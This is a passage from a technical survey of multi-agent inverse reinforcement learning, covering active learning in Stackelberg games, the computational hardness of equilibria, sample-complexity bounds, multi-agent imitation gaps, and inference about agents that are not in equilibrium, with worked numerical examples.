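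At the crossing with λ = 1, a leader who always goes straight would learn very little about the other driver, who fails to swerve about once in 8,100 encounters. A leader who goes straight 10% of the time sees the other driver swerve half the time. But repeating that policy only confirms the same equation, so another policy eventually becomes more informative.

Theorem 3 states that, with high probability, the sub-optimality after K rounds is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on S/λ. This matches the lower bound's dependence on K but is larger by a factor of √d. Bergerault and colleagues also state a bound of order √(d/K) for the expected sub-optimality. That bound would match the lower bound's dependence on d as well, but it doesn't follow from Theorem 3 as printed.

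The theorem also requires a long warm-up, whose length is proportional to

(S/λ) e^(2S/λ) |B| d²,

up to logarithmic factors. The exponential reflects how rarely a nearly rational follower makes an informative mistake. If the observer of the crossing treats each of the driver's four payoffs as a separate weight, S must be at least 10.1, and at λ = 1 the exponential alone is about 600 million. The algorithm can run with a short warm-up or none, but the theorem then no longer applies.

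*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) had already proposed that a leader choose its actions to learn about a noisy follower. According to Bergerault and colleagues, the analysis of that method applies only in the limit of many observations, whereas their own analysis bounds the loss after a finite number.

### The anti-poaching experiment

Bergerault and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated version of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. The park is a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible cells. Rangers choose probabilities for 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and a poacher who knows these probabilities picks one of the 23 cells. The poacher's reward is proportional to

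v_b − (2/3) c_ab v_b,

where v_b is the value of cell b and c_ab is the share of it that patrol a covers. A fully covered cell is thus worth a third as much to the poacher as an uncovered one. The algorithms knew the features (coverage, value and their product) and had to infer the three weights.

The comparison included two leaders that chose policies at random, one picking a single policy at the start and the other picking a new one in every round. Three other methods learned from a fixed equilibrium and could not set the rangers' policy. One of these was a least-squares method based on the work of Liao and colleagues, which used the fact that the game was zero-sum. It was also given the rangers' actions, so it had twice as many observations.

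Across 50 repetitions, with up to 1,600 poacher actions as training data, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative on the rangers' original objective, though its lead over the best fixed-equilibrium method was small. The difference was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new objectives, which prioritised the cells differently, and computed new patrols from the rewards already inferred.

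The results are evidence that well-chosen policies speed up learning, but they don't test the impossibility result. With three weights and 23 cells, a single patrol policy normally supplies more than enough equations, so a fixed-equilibrium method should also find the weights eventually. The results also suggest that the theoretical warm-up is far longer than necessary. The formula gives roughly 100,000 rounds for this game, before constants and logarithmic factors, but the researchers used 50 or none and found little difference between the two.

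Another simulation shows the benefit of choosing a policy more directly. The leader has m actions, and only action 1 affects the follower's reward. The leader gets 0.75 for any other action. If it plays action 1, it gets 1 when the follower chooses the action the leader wants, which a follower with λ = 0.5 does 88% of the time. A leader who knows nothing about the follower would expect this to happen only 50% of the time, and would choose another action for the certain 0.75. Random policies seldom use action 1 when m is large, so they reveal little about the follower's reward. The active algorithm learned this reward quickly, and its advantage over the random policies grew with m.

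### From repeated one-step games to Markov games

Bergerault and colleagues study a one-step game that two players repeat, in both their theory and their experiments. The poacher picks a cell, the round ends, and no state carries over. The paper leaves games with several states as an open problem, because the leader would have to steer play into informative states as well as choose informative actions. The guarantees also depend on the reward being linear. Any reward in a finite game can be written as linear by giving each joint action its own weight, but d is then |A| × |B|, which is 529 in the park instead of 3.

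The follower must also respond to each policy as if there were no later rounds. A poacher who realised that the rangers were learning might avoid the most valuable cells for a while to make the rangers underestimate their value. The algorithm would treat this avoidance as evidence that the cells were less rewarding to the poacher.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* covers Markov games with several steps. In one example, a robot opens doors for a person in a maze and has to work out where the person wants to go. An inner loop fits the person's reward to the latest trajectories, and an outer loop changes the robot's policy to increase the robot's own return. The paper proves that this procedure converges at a rate of 1/√K over K iterations, but not that the inferred reward is accurate. The robot also doesn't choose its policy in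 order to learn, so if opening the same door every time earns a good return, it may never find out where the person would have gone through another door.

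## How much computation and data do the approaches need?

Computing an equilibrium from known rewards is intractable in the worst case, whereas finding rewards for a known equilibrium only requires solving linear inequalities. This is the main computational argument for holding the observed policies fixed. Data are a separate problem because the number of unknown payoffs grows exponentially with the number of agents, and even unlimited recordings of equilibrium play can leave out the states that a deviating agent would reach.

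### Computing an equilibrium

Linear programming finds an optimal policy for a single-agent MDP with known rewards in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Efficient algorithms also find approximate equilibria of two-player zero-sum Markov games. With general-sum rewards, computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-step game, and Garrido-Merchán notes that this hardness carries over to Markov games.

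PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example is an exponentially large network of points joined by arrows, where every point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given a point with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist because the line from the given point has to end somewhere, but following the arrows may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every problem in the class solvable in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

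In one-step games, a weaker solution concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, avoids the difficulty because linear programming can compute one efficiently. It is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by choosing its own action before learning the one drawn for it. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that the difficulty returns in Markov games if policies must be stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. Approximating an equilibrium that holds from every state is then PPAD-hard, even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant error. If the equilibrium condition only has to hold on average over starting states, the hardness result depends on an unproven conjecture about PPAD.

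Their proof uses games in which the players take turns. Only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves a similar hardness result without turn-taking, for games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, even if each player has just two actions.

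The problem becomes tractable again if policies may also depend on the step number. The solver cuts the game off after about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, or about 46 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. It then solves the last step as a one-step game and works backwards. This relaxation is less attractive in the inverse problem, because the observer would have to estimate a separate policy for each step from the same recordings.

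A quantal response equilibrium can be as hard to compute as an approximate Nash equilibrium when λ is small. An agent at a quantal response equilibrium falls short of its best return by at most λ log|Aᵢ|/(1 − γ), the largest possible entropy bonus, so a small λ makes the equilibrium approximately Nash. The computation is often easy when λ is large. At the crossing with λ = 3, letting the drivers respond to each other in turn reduces the distance from equilibrium by at least 31% per round, so 38 rounds reduce it a millionfold.

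All these hardness results concern the worst case. A solver may find an equilibrium of a particular traffic model quickly, but no known method guarantees this for every game an observer might guess during the search.

### Finding rewards for a known equilibrium

Suppose the observer knows the policies π and the transition probabilities T. For every agent i, state s and action aᵢ, the Nash condition is

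Σ over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s),

where

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)
Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qᵢ(s, a).

The left side of the inequality is agent i's return if it takes action aᵢ once and then goes back to its observed policy. Since π and T are known, Qᵢ and Vᵢ are linear in the unknown rewards, and so is the inequality. Lin and colleagues derived this condition for two players, and Freihaut and Ramponi extended it to any number of agents.

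The observer only needs to check single actions, because a policy in an MDP is optimal if no single change of action can improve it. With four states and five actions, an agent has 5⁴ = 625 deterministic policies, but the observer needs only 4 × 5 = 20 inequalities to rule out a gain from switching to any of them. The table shows how the problem grows with the number of agents.

| Agents | Entries in one agent's reward for joint actions | Entries in one agent's reward for its own action | Inequalities for all agents |
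|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 20 | 80 |
| 6 | 62,500 | 20 | 120 |

The number of inequalities grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of payoffs in a reward for joint actions grows exponentially. If the observed policies are deterministic, agent i's inequalities include only its payoffs against the others' observed actions. With six agents, these are 20 of agent i's 62,500 payoffs, and the inequalities do not constrain the other 62,480. If the others randomise over all their actions, every payoff appears in the inequalities, and each inequality averages over the 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions of the other five agents.

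A linear programme can find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the reward table, but the observer needs an objective that rules out trivial rewards such as zero. If the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, the observer only has to solve equations.

Checking a proposed answer is also easy. To compute the Nash gap of given policies under given rewards, the observer solves one induced MDP per agent. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the observer only needs to consider stationary policies, because when the others' policies depend only on the state, an agent can't do better by remembering what happened earlier.

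### When the inverse problem becomes hard

The linear method assumes that the observer knows the form of the rewards. With many agents, a full table of rewards is too large, so the observer needs a compact description. For instance, each driver's reward might depend only on the actions of a few nearby drivers. Freihaut and Ramponi report that Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers studied such games in 2015 and developed polynomial-time algorithms for inferring payoffs from coarse correlated equilibria when the observer knows the game's structure. Kuleshov and Schrijvers also noted that the problem is otherwise NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

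If any of 30 other drivers could matter to a given driver, a method that selects the relevant ones has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets to choose from. A full table of joint actions for all 31 drivers avoids this choice, but with five actions per driver it would have 5³¹ entries per state.

The problem also becomes computationally hard again if the observer wants more than a reward that makes the recorded play an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest looking for rewards that make the recorded play the only equilibrium, which would prevent the bad equilibria behind their Proposition 3.4. But Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player one-step game has a second Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general. The observer can avoid that test by considering only rewards that make each observed action best whatever the other players do, but this excludes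 many games that could be the true one, including Chicken.

The third source of hardness is the nested scheme, which solves a game for every reward it tries. If the outer loop takes 500 steps, the observer must compute 500 equilibria, and each computation may be slow or return a different equilibrium from the one in the recordings. The single-agent reduction instead solves an MDP for each agent at each step. With six agents, that is 3,000 MDPs, each solvable in polynomial time.

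### Removing the inner equilibrium computation

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, avoid the nesting without splitting the problem into separate inference tasks. Let θ be the unknown parameters of the agents' payoffs. In the notation used here, they solve

min over θ of max over π′ of Σᵢ [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ; θ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ; θ)].

Here π is the set of observed policies, and π′ contains one alternative policy for each agent. Each alternative is evaluated only against the other agents' observed policies, so the inner maximisation is a set of best-response problems and does not require computing a new equilibrium. The maximum is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. If it is zero, the observed policies are an equilibrium under θ.

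For example, suppose the row driver always swerves, the column driver always goes straight, and only the crash payoff is unknown. If the observer guesses +2, the row driver could gain 3 by going straight. Lowering the guess reduces this gain, and at −1 it disappears. Any lower crash payoff would fit equally well. The observer never has to compute the equilibria of the guessed games.

For one agent, the objective is the same as in Fu and colleagues' reduction. Summing the agents' gains lets several agents share parameters, which the separate version does not allow. Under regularity conditions on the payoffs, Goktas and colleagues obtain polynomial-time algorithms that adjust the payoffs and deviations by following gradients.

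The method needs those gradients, either exact or estimated from samples. Freihaut and Ramponi describe this assumption as access to samples from the reward function and regard it as a simplification of the problem. An observer with a simulator and a formula for the payoffs can supply them, but one with only recordings of states and actions cannot.

### How many samples does the feasible set require?

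An observer usually has to estimate the policies and the transition probabilities. Freihaut and Ramponi ask how much data this takes if the observer has a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and joint action. Their algorithm queries every combination equally often. For demonstrators at a pure Nash equilibrium, a sufficient number of samples is of order

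γ² R_max² |S| |A₁| |A₂| ⋯ |Aₙ| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The factors have the following origins:

- |S| |A₁| ⋯ |Aₙ| is the number of combinations of a state and a joint action, each of which the algorithm has to sample.
- Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many.
- R_max is the largest possible reward, and doubling all rewards while keeping ε fixed has the same effect as halving ε.
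- An error in the transition probabilities affects future values, which can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), and the resulting reward errors accumulate over a further 1/(1 − γ) steps. The product is 1/(1 − γ)², which the square root turns into a fourth power.
- The factor γ² appears because errors in the transitions affect only future rewards.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 810,000 samples for two agents with five actions each in a four-state game, when rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. Six such agents need about 506 million samples, and two agents at γ = 0.99 need 9.8 billion. Estimating the policies adds few samples, because one observation in each state reveals a deterministic policy.

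For two agents at a quantal response equilibrium, the bound is

γ² R_max² |S| |A| |B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴),

where Δ is the smallest probability that either agent gives to any action. The extra factor comes from reconstructing payoffs for joint actions. If hats mark estimated quantities, Freihaut and Ramponi show that for every reward in the true feasible set there is one in the estimated set with an error of at most

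[λ |log μ(a | s) − log μ̂(a | s)| + γ × transition error + R_max × error in ν] / (ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s)).

Let Δ be the smallest probability in the two agents' policies. Dividing by two small probabilities can multiply an error by 1/Δ², and compensating for this takes 1/Δ⁴ times as many samples. At the crossing with λ = 3, Δ is 0.32, so this is about 95 times as many. In the equilibrium at λ = 1 where one driver goes straight only once in 500 encounters, it is about 60 billion times as many.

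The factor can be very large when agents are nearly rational. Bergerault and colleagues put 1/Δ on the order of |B|e^(2S/λ) in the worst case, where S bounds the size of the reward weights. With five actions, S = 1 and λ = 0.5, this expression is about 273, and its fourth power is about 5.6 billion.

Taken literally, the second formula requires zero samples for a one-step game, where γ = 0, but the observer would still need samples to estimate the action probabilities. The formula is more useful for seeing how the number of samples needed grows in games with many steps.

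Both results are upper bounds for uniform sampling, so other methods may need fewer samples. For instance, an observer who already knows the policies and wants to find one reward that rationalises deterministic play needs transition probabilities only for the observed joint actions and for deviations by one agent. With six agents, this leaves 25 joint actions in each of the four states, or 100 combinations of state and joint action instead of 62,500. Recordings of that play would contain at most four of these combinations, one for each state, so the observer would still need a simulator or other knowledge of the dynamics.

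Freihaut and Ramponi defend the dependence on all joint actions by comparing it with results on learning equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, learners who can't use the rewards while collecting data also need a number of samples that depends on |A| × |B|, the product of the two players' action counts. Knowing the rewards can reduce this requirement. Garrido-Merchán describes V-learning, a family of methods whose data requirement grows with the size of the largest individual action set instead of the product. With six agents and five actions each, that size is 5, while the product is 15,625. But these methods return correlated policies that depend on the history of play, not a stationary Nash equilibrium.

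A small ε guarantees only that for each reward in the true feasible set, the estimated set contains one that leads to a small Nash gap, and vice versa. It doesn't determine which reward the observer should choose, so collecting more samples cannot remove the ambiguities of the feasible set itself.

### Why matching returns does not bound the Nash gap

Tang and colleagues show why an observer of several agents can't avoid this choice by checking what the agents earn. The check is to infer rewards, compute policies from them, and accept the answer if the agents earn as much as the demonstrators did. It works for one agent but fails for several. Tang and colleagues define the value gap as the largest amount by which any agent earns less under the learned policies than under the demonstrated ones. The regret gap is the increase, from the demonstrated policies to the learned ones, in the most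 that any agent could gain by deviating. When the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium and agents choose independently, the regret gap is the learned policies' Nash gap.

With a single agent, the two gaps are equal. The best return after a deviation is the optimal return of the MDP, whatever policy the agent was following, so it cancels when we subtract one regret from the other, leaving only the difference between the learned and demonstrated returns.

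With several agents, the return after a deviation depends on how the others behave. Write J_L and J_E for an agent's return when everyone follows the learned or the expert policies, and add a prime if this agent deviates. Its gain from deviating is

J_L′ − J_L = (J_L′ − J_E′) + (J_E′ − J_E) + (J_E − J_L).

Imitation makes the last term small. The middle term is at most zero if the experts are in equilibrium. The first term depends on how differently the other agents' learned and expert policies respond to the deviator, possibly in states missing from the recorded data.

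In the game from Tang and colleagues' proof, the first term accounts for the entire gap. Two agents share a reward and choose among three actions. Both experts start with a₁, which leads to a path without rewards. If agent 1 chose a₂ instead, play would reach a state where both experts would choose a₃ and still get no reward. The learned policies match the experts' except that both agents choose a₁ in this state, which the experts never visit. Agent 1 can then choose a₂ both at the start and in this state to reach a path with a reward of 1 per step, which gains it 98 in a game of 100 steps.

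Practising in a simulator helps a great deal for a single agent, or for a group that always follows its instructions, but it does not solve the problem when agents may deviate. If H is the number of steps and ε the imitation error per step, behavioural cloning has a worst-case value gap of order εH², because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states and further mistakes. An IRL method that tries out its policies in the simulator can reduce this to εH. But Tang and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret gap has the same order for both methods, even when the recordings cover every state. An IRL method can use the simulator to find out where a deviation leads, but not what the experts would have done there.

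### Which deviations must the recordings cover?

The coverage condition in Tang and colleagues' analysis requires every state to appear in the demonstrations, including states that no agent would want to reach. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, replace it with a weaker one. In a two-player game, let μ and ν be the demonstrators' policies and μ̂ and ν̂ the policies learned by behavioural cloning. Let d^(μ,ν)(s) be the discounted share of time that the demonstrators spend in state s. The single policy deviation concentrability coefficient is

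C = max over μ′, s of d^(μ′,ν)(s) / d^(μ,ν)(s) + max over ν′, s of d^(μ,ν′)(s) / d^(μ,ν)(s),

where μ′ is a best response to ν̂ and ν′ a best response to μ̂. Each ratio compares how often a deviation leads to a state with how often the recordings contain it. Suppose a state takes up 1% of the demonstrators' time and 5% of the time after a deviation. It contributes a ratio of 5, whereas Tang and colleagues' factor 1/β would be at least 100. A state that no best response reaches doesn't matter at all.

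In the side-road example, the learned column driver gives way, so the row driver's best response is to turn off. The recordings contain no time on the side road, so C is infinite. If the learned column driver had blocked the row driver, staying on the main road would have been the best response and C could have been finite. C depends on the learned policies, so an observer can't calculate it from the recordings alone.

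For zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the Nash gap (here the sum of both players' possible gains) is at most

C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(|S| A log²(2|S|/δ) / N),

where A is the size of the larger action set and N the number of recorded trajectories. The bound contains A instead of the product of the action sets, because behavioural cloning estimates each player's policy separately and needs no transition probabilities. It is still very conservative. With four states, five actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and the smallest possible C, which is 2, guaranteeing a gap below 1 would take about 1.3 billion trajectories. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) later determined exactly how the data requirement depends on a coefficient of this kind, and proved that no method without further access to the experts can improve on behavioural cloning's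 rate.

If C is infinite, even unlimited data may not close the Nash gap. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the gap stays above a constant, even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities.

Known features can make coverage easier. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) replaces the ratios for individual states and actions with a feature coefficient that is never larger. For example, if a driver's long-run reward depends only on the distance to the other car, recordings need to cover the relevant distances but not every pair of positions. The advantage disappears if the features include irrelevant details of the state.

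The other remedy is to ask the experts what they would do in unrecorded states. The table compares what the methods require and how their computation and data needs grow. A best-response oracle is a procedure that returns an agent's best policy against any given opponent.

| Method | Main requirement | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Finite C | Order 1/ε² | Direct formula |
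| MALICE | Recordings of every state | Not specified | Exponential in the number of states |
| BLADES | Experts who answer queries | Not specified | Exponential in the number of states |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries and a best-response oracle | Order 1/ε⁴ | Polynomial |
| MURMAIL | Queries | Order 1/ε⁸ | Polynomial |

Tang and colleagues' algorithms, MALICE and BLADES, require a lot of computation because they loop over every possible deviation. Freihaut and colleagues designed MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL to avoid this. MURMAIL needs no oracle because it explores by choosing deviations according to the learner's uncertainty about the experts, but halving ε multiplies its bound on the number of queries by 256, compared with 16 for MAIL-BRO. MURMAIL's bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)¹², which is a trillion at γ = 0.9, so it shows that polynomial learning is possible but not that the method is practical.

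*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies when a small imitation error ensures a small Nash gap. It proves that Markov games in general have no consistent bound, meaning a bound on the gap that falls to zero along with the error. Extensions of single-agent imitation to groups often assume such a bound implicitly. The paper obtains a guarantee for behavioural cloning when the expert has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. For example, a low price is always better for the two shops. If each learned policy charges the high price 1% of the time, and doing so never costs a shop more than 5, neither shop can gain more than 0.05 by deviating, because errors in the other shop's learned policy don't change which price is best.

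## What if the observed agents are not in equilibrium?

Real agents may be careless, misinformed or still learning, in which case their joint behaviour is not an equilibrium. The single-agent reduction only requires the agent whose reward is being inferred to respond well to what the others actually do, while a joint equilibrium model requires this of every agent. The reduction therefore tolerates irrational opponents, but it fails when agents respond to something the observer's state leaves out, such as a signal or the history of play.

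### One agent's rationality or everyone's

Suppose the column driver at the crossing is reading a phone and goes straight in half of all encounters, whatever the payoffs. The row driver has noticed this and chooses by a softmax with λ = 3. Swerving is better by 4 on average, so the row driver swerves 79% of the time. An observer who knows λ and every payoff except that of a crash can infer the advantage of 4 from the 79%, and then the true crash payoff of −10. The calculation uses only how often the column driver goes straight, so it works even though that driver is irrational.

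A joint model that gives both drivers the same crash payoff must also fit the column driver's behavior. Against a row driver who swerves 79% of the time, going straight half the time makes sense only if a crash is worth about −4.8. The row driver's data imply a different value, so any compromise gets the row driver's payoff wrong. If the model lets the payoffs differ, only the column driver's inferred reward is wrong. Fu and colleagues assume that all the demonstrators are rational, but they prove separately for each agent that the observed policy fits the inferred reward.

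The row driver also has to predict the column driver correctly. Suppose the row driver wrongly believes the column driver swerves 95% of the time and therefore always goes straight. An observer who sees the column driver swerve only half the time and assumes the row driver knows this will conclude that a crash is no worse than −2.

Economists have found mistaken beliefs of this kind in real markets. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study by Aguirregabiria and Magesan of how McDonald's and Burger King decided how many stores to operate in the UK. The study found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and that assuming correct beliefs led to underestimating the effect of competition. To separate beliefs from payoffs, the method requires a variable that directly affects one firm's profits but influences the other firm only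 through that other firm's beliefs about its rival. It also requires reliable estimates of those beliefs at two values of the variable.

### Opponents who change and signals the observer can't see

Suppose the column driver swerves in 95% of encounters in the first half of the recordings and 50% in the second half. The row driver always goes straight in the first half and always swerves in the second, which is the best response in each case. An observer who pools the recordings sees a column driver who swerves 72.5% of the time and a row driver who seems indifferent between going straight and swerving. That indifference would imply a crash payoff of about −3.6.

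Analysing the two halves separately removes the error, but shows only that the crash payoff lies between −20 and −2. An observer who doesn't know when the column driver changed can instead assume no regret, meaning that the row driver earned at least as much over the whole recording as any single action would have earned against the same opposing actions. Here this assumption gives the same range. Fu and colleagues cite 2015 work by Denis Nekipelov and others that uses it in place of Nash equilibrium in auctions.

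A hidden signal, such as the traffic light in the earlier example, causes a different problem. The observer can add it to the state, but may not know which signals the agents see. *Estimating Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure* (Koh, 2022) addresses this with the Markov correlated equilibrium. This concept covers every outcome that could arise in an equilibrium with state-dependent policies if the players saw more signals than the observer assumes. In a one-step game like the crossing, the observer tests each driver's choices against the recorded frequencies of joint actions, instead of multiplying the two drivers' separate frequencies. Because this approach assumes less about what the players see, it generally leaves a set of possible payoffs.

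### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Agents can also react to what happened earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one agent's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the agents meet once, a selfish agent defects, which pays more whatever the other does. If they meet repeatedly, they can support cooperation with a threat: both cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect for ever. An agent who keeps cooperating gets 3/(1 − γ), while one who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

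3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14.

The recordings show two agents who always cooperate. In a model without memory, each agent faces an opponent who cooperates unconditionally, so defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. To explain why neither agent defects, the observer must infer a taste for cooperating worth at least 2 per round. A Markov game without memory leads to the same conclusion, so modelling both agents jointly doesn't help.

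The observer might interpret this taste as altruism. If an agent gives weight h to the other's payoff, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3h and defecting is worth 5, so h must be at least 2/3. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) study rewards of this form in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They prove that recordings of one group leave the agents' own rewards ambiguous even if their altruism is known, and that observing the same agents in several sufficiently different groups can remove this ambiguity. They assume that an agent's altruism doesn't depend on its partner.

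The mistake in the prisoner's dilemma would also show up with a new partner. Against someone who always defects, a selfish agent would defect, but an agent with h ≥ 2/3 would still cooperate, because 5h is more than 1 + h.

The true payoffs can explain the cooperation if the observer adds to the state whether anyone has defected yet. Each agent's induced MDP then has two states. Defecting in the first, where no one has defected yet, earns 5 but leads permanently to the second, where the other agent always defects. If γ ≥ 0.5, cooperating in the first state is optimal for a selfish agent, and the single-agent reduction works.

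However, the recordings never include the second state, because the agents never carry out the threat, so the observer has to learn about it from another source. If behavioural cloning predicts that the other agent would go on cooperating after a defection, the observer will again infer that the agent likes cooperating.

The inferred reward can also depend on which threat the observer assumes. Under tit for tat, each agent copies what the other did in the previous round, and a selfish agent keeps cooperating only if γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, an observer who assumed tit for tat would have to infer a taste for cooperating of at least 0.2, while an observer who assumed permanent defection would not have to infer any.

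Accidental defections would help the observer tell the threats apart. If each agent defected by mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake would come after about 50 rounds on average, and the other agent's response would reveal the threat. An observer who could join the game could also defect deliberately.

If the state includes the complete recent history, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds remembered. With four possible joint actions per round, remembering the last five rounds requires 4⁵ = 1,024 states. Representing the threat of permanent defection requires only two states, but the observer has to know which fact the agents are tracking.

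### Inferring what agents believe about one another

An observer can model an agent's beliefs about the others instead of assuming that they are correct. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, do this for teammates who may be meeting for the first time. Theory of mind is the ability to explain what others do by their beliefs and goals. The method has two phases:

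1. The observer lists several profiles for each agent, usually possible reward functions, and assumes that its teammates start with a probability for each profile. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after every recorded action.
2. For each agent in turn, the observer runs maximum-entropy IRL, simulating the teammates according to the beliefs the agent would have held at each step.

Suppose the row driver thinks the column driver is equally likely to be cautious, swerving 98% of the time, or careless, swerving half the time. At first the row driver sees a 26% chance that the column driver will go straight, and so swerves. After seeing the column driver swerve three times, the row driver thinks there is only a 12% chance that the column driver is careless and an 8% chance that the column driver will go straight next time. Going straight is now better for the row driver. If the column driver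 is cautious, an observer who assumes the row driver knew this from the start will count the row driver's first three choices as mistakes.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A medic and an explorer searched a grid for victims, and both had to be present to evacuate a victim. The data were 16 runs of 25 steps each. The table gives some of the inferred reward weights under three assumptions about what each agent believed about its teammate.

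| Reward feature | True weight | Knows teammate's true goals | Updates beliefs; profiles include true goals | Updates beliefs; profiles exclude true goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: distance to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

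Wu and colleagues describe the weights inferred with updated beliefs as very close to those in the third column, which is true for the medic but not for the explorer. The weights in the third column are also far from the true ones, so not all of the error comes from uncertainty about beliefs. The inferred rewards were better at reproducing behaviour, such as how often each agent searched or evacuated, than at matching the true weights. In a fourth condition, where each agent believed that its teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights did not converge.

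In a second test, the demonstrators started out unsure of each other's goals. Under the inferred rewards, each agent's reward-feature totals differed from those in the demonstrations by about 2.6. In the first test, even rerunning the true rewards with different random seeds produced differences of 2.3 to 2.4. This is encouraging, but the simulated demonstrators updated their beliefs as the method assumes. Real people may not, and the observer still has to choose suitable profiles.

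Level-k reasoning models beliefs more rigidly. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule, and every other agent responds as if its opponents were one level below it. If a level-0 driver tosses a coin at the crossing, a level-1 driver swerves, a level-2 driver goes straight and a level-3 driver swerves again. Two level-1 drivers both swerve, which is not a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs. An observer who assumed Nash equilibrium would wrongly infer that neither driver gains by going straight when the other swerves.

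*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Suboptimal Demonstrations and Alternative Solution Concepts* (Bergerson, 2021) describes a method by Ran Tian and colleagues that infers rewards and reasoning levels together. They applied it to recordings of drivers forced to merge. The method assumes that each driver's level stays constant, but levels seemed to fluctuate in the recordings while the drivers competed to go first.

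### Belief-conditioned inference from recordings

*MA-UITD*, the October 2026 method that works without a simulator, gives every agent an explicit belief about what the others will do. Agent i chooses by a softmax of

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = ψᵢ(s, aᵢ) · wᵢ.

The vector ψᵢ contains the discounted totals of the reward features that agent i expects after taking action aᵢ, given its belief about the others, and wᵢ contains its weights for these features. The model gives a quantal response equilibrium if each agent's belief matches the others' actual policies, and a noisy form of level-k reasoning if agents expect the others to reason one level below themselves.

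The method learns the features, their expected totals and the weights from two requirements. First, the actions that agents took should score higher than alternatives. Second, the expected totals have to be consistent over time, so that on average

ψᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) = Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γψᵢ(sₜ₊₁, aᵢ,ₜ₊₁),

where Φ(s) lists the reward features of state s. Every recorded transition already reflects what the other agents did, so averaging over the recordings also averages over their behaviour. The observer doesn't need a separate model of the opponents or the dynamics.

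In practice, though, *MA-UITD* sets every agent's beliefs to the others' recorded behaviour. It therefore assumes that beliefs are correct and could not detect that a driver overestimates how often others swerve. If all agents meet this assumption and choose independently, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, so the method relaxes the equilibrium assumption less than its formulation suggests. The paper leaves inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work.

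In one experiment, two agents played a game called Gems, where each could collect a gem of its own colour for a reward of 1 or they could collect a purple gem together for 6. Half the demonstrations were cooperative and half competitive. Policies based on the inferred rewards collected purple gems 45% of the time, compared with 50% in the demonstrations. Policies from Yu and colleagues' adversarial method never collected any. In versions with continuous actions, the correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.83 in a cooperative task to 0.34 for the adversary in a competitive one.

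The *MA-UITD* paper also applies its method to pairs of mice that had to enter the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse became the leader and the other the follower. The inferred rewards suggested that leaders cared mainly about their own location, while followers also valued being close to their partner. The difference between leaders and followers was statistically significant at a short distance (P = 0.026), but there were only five pairs.

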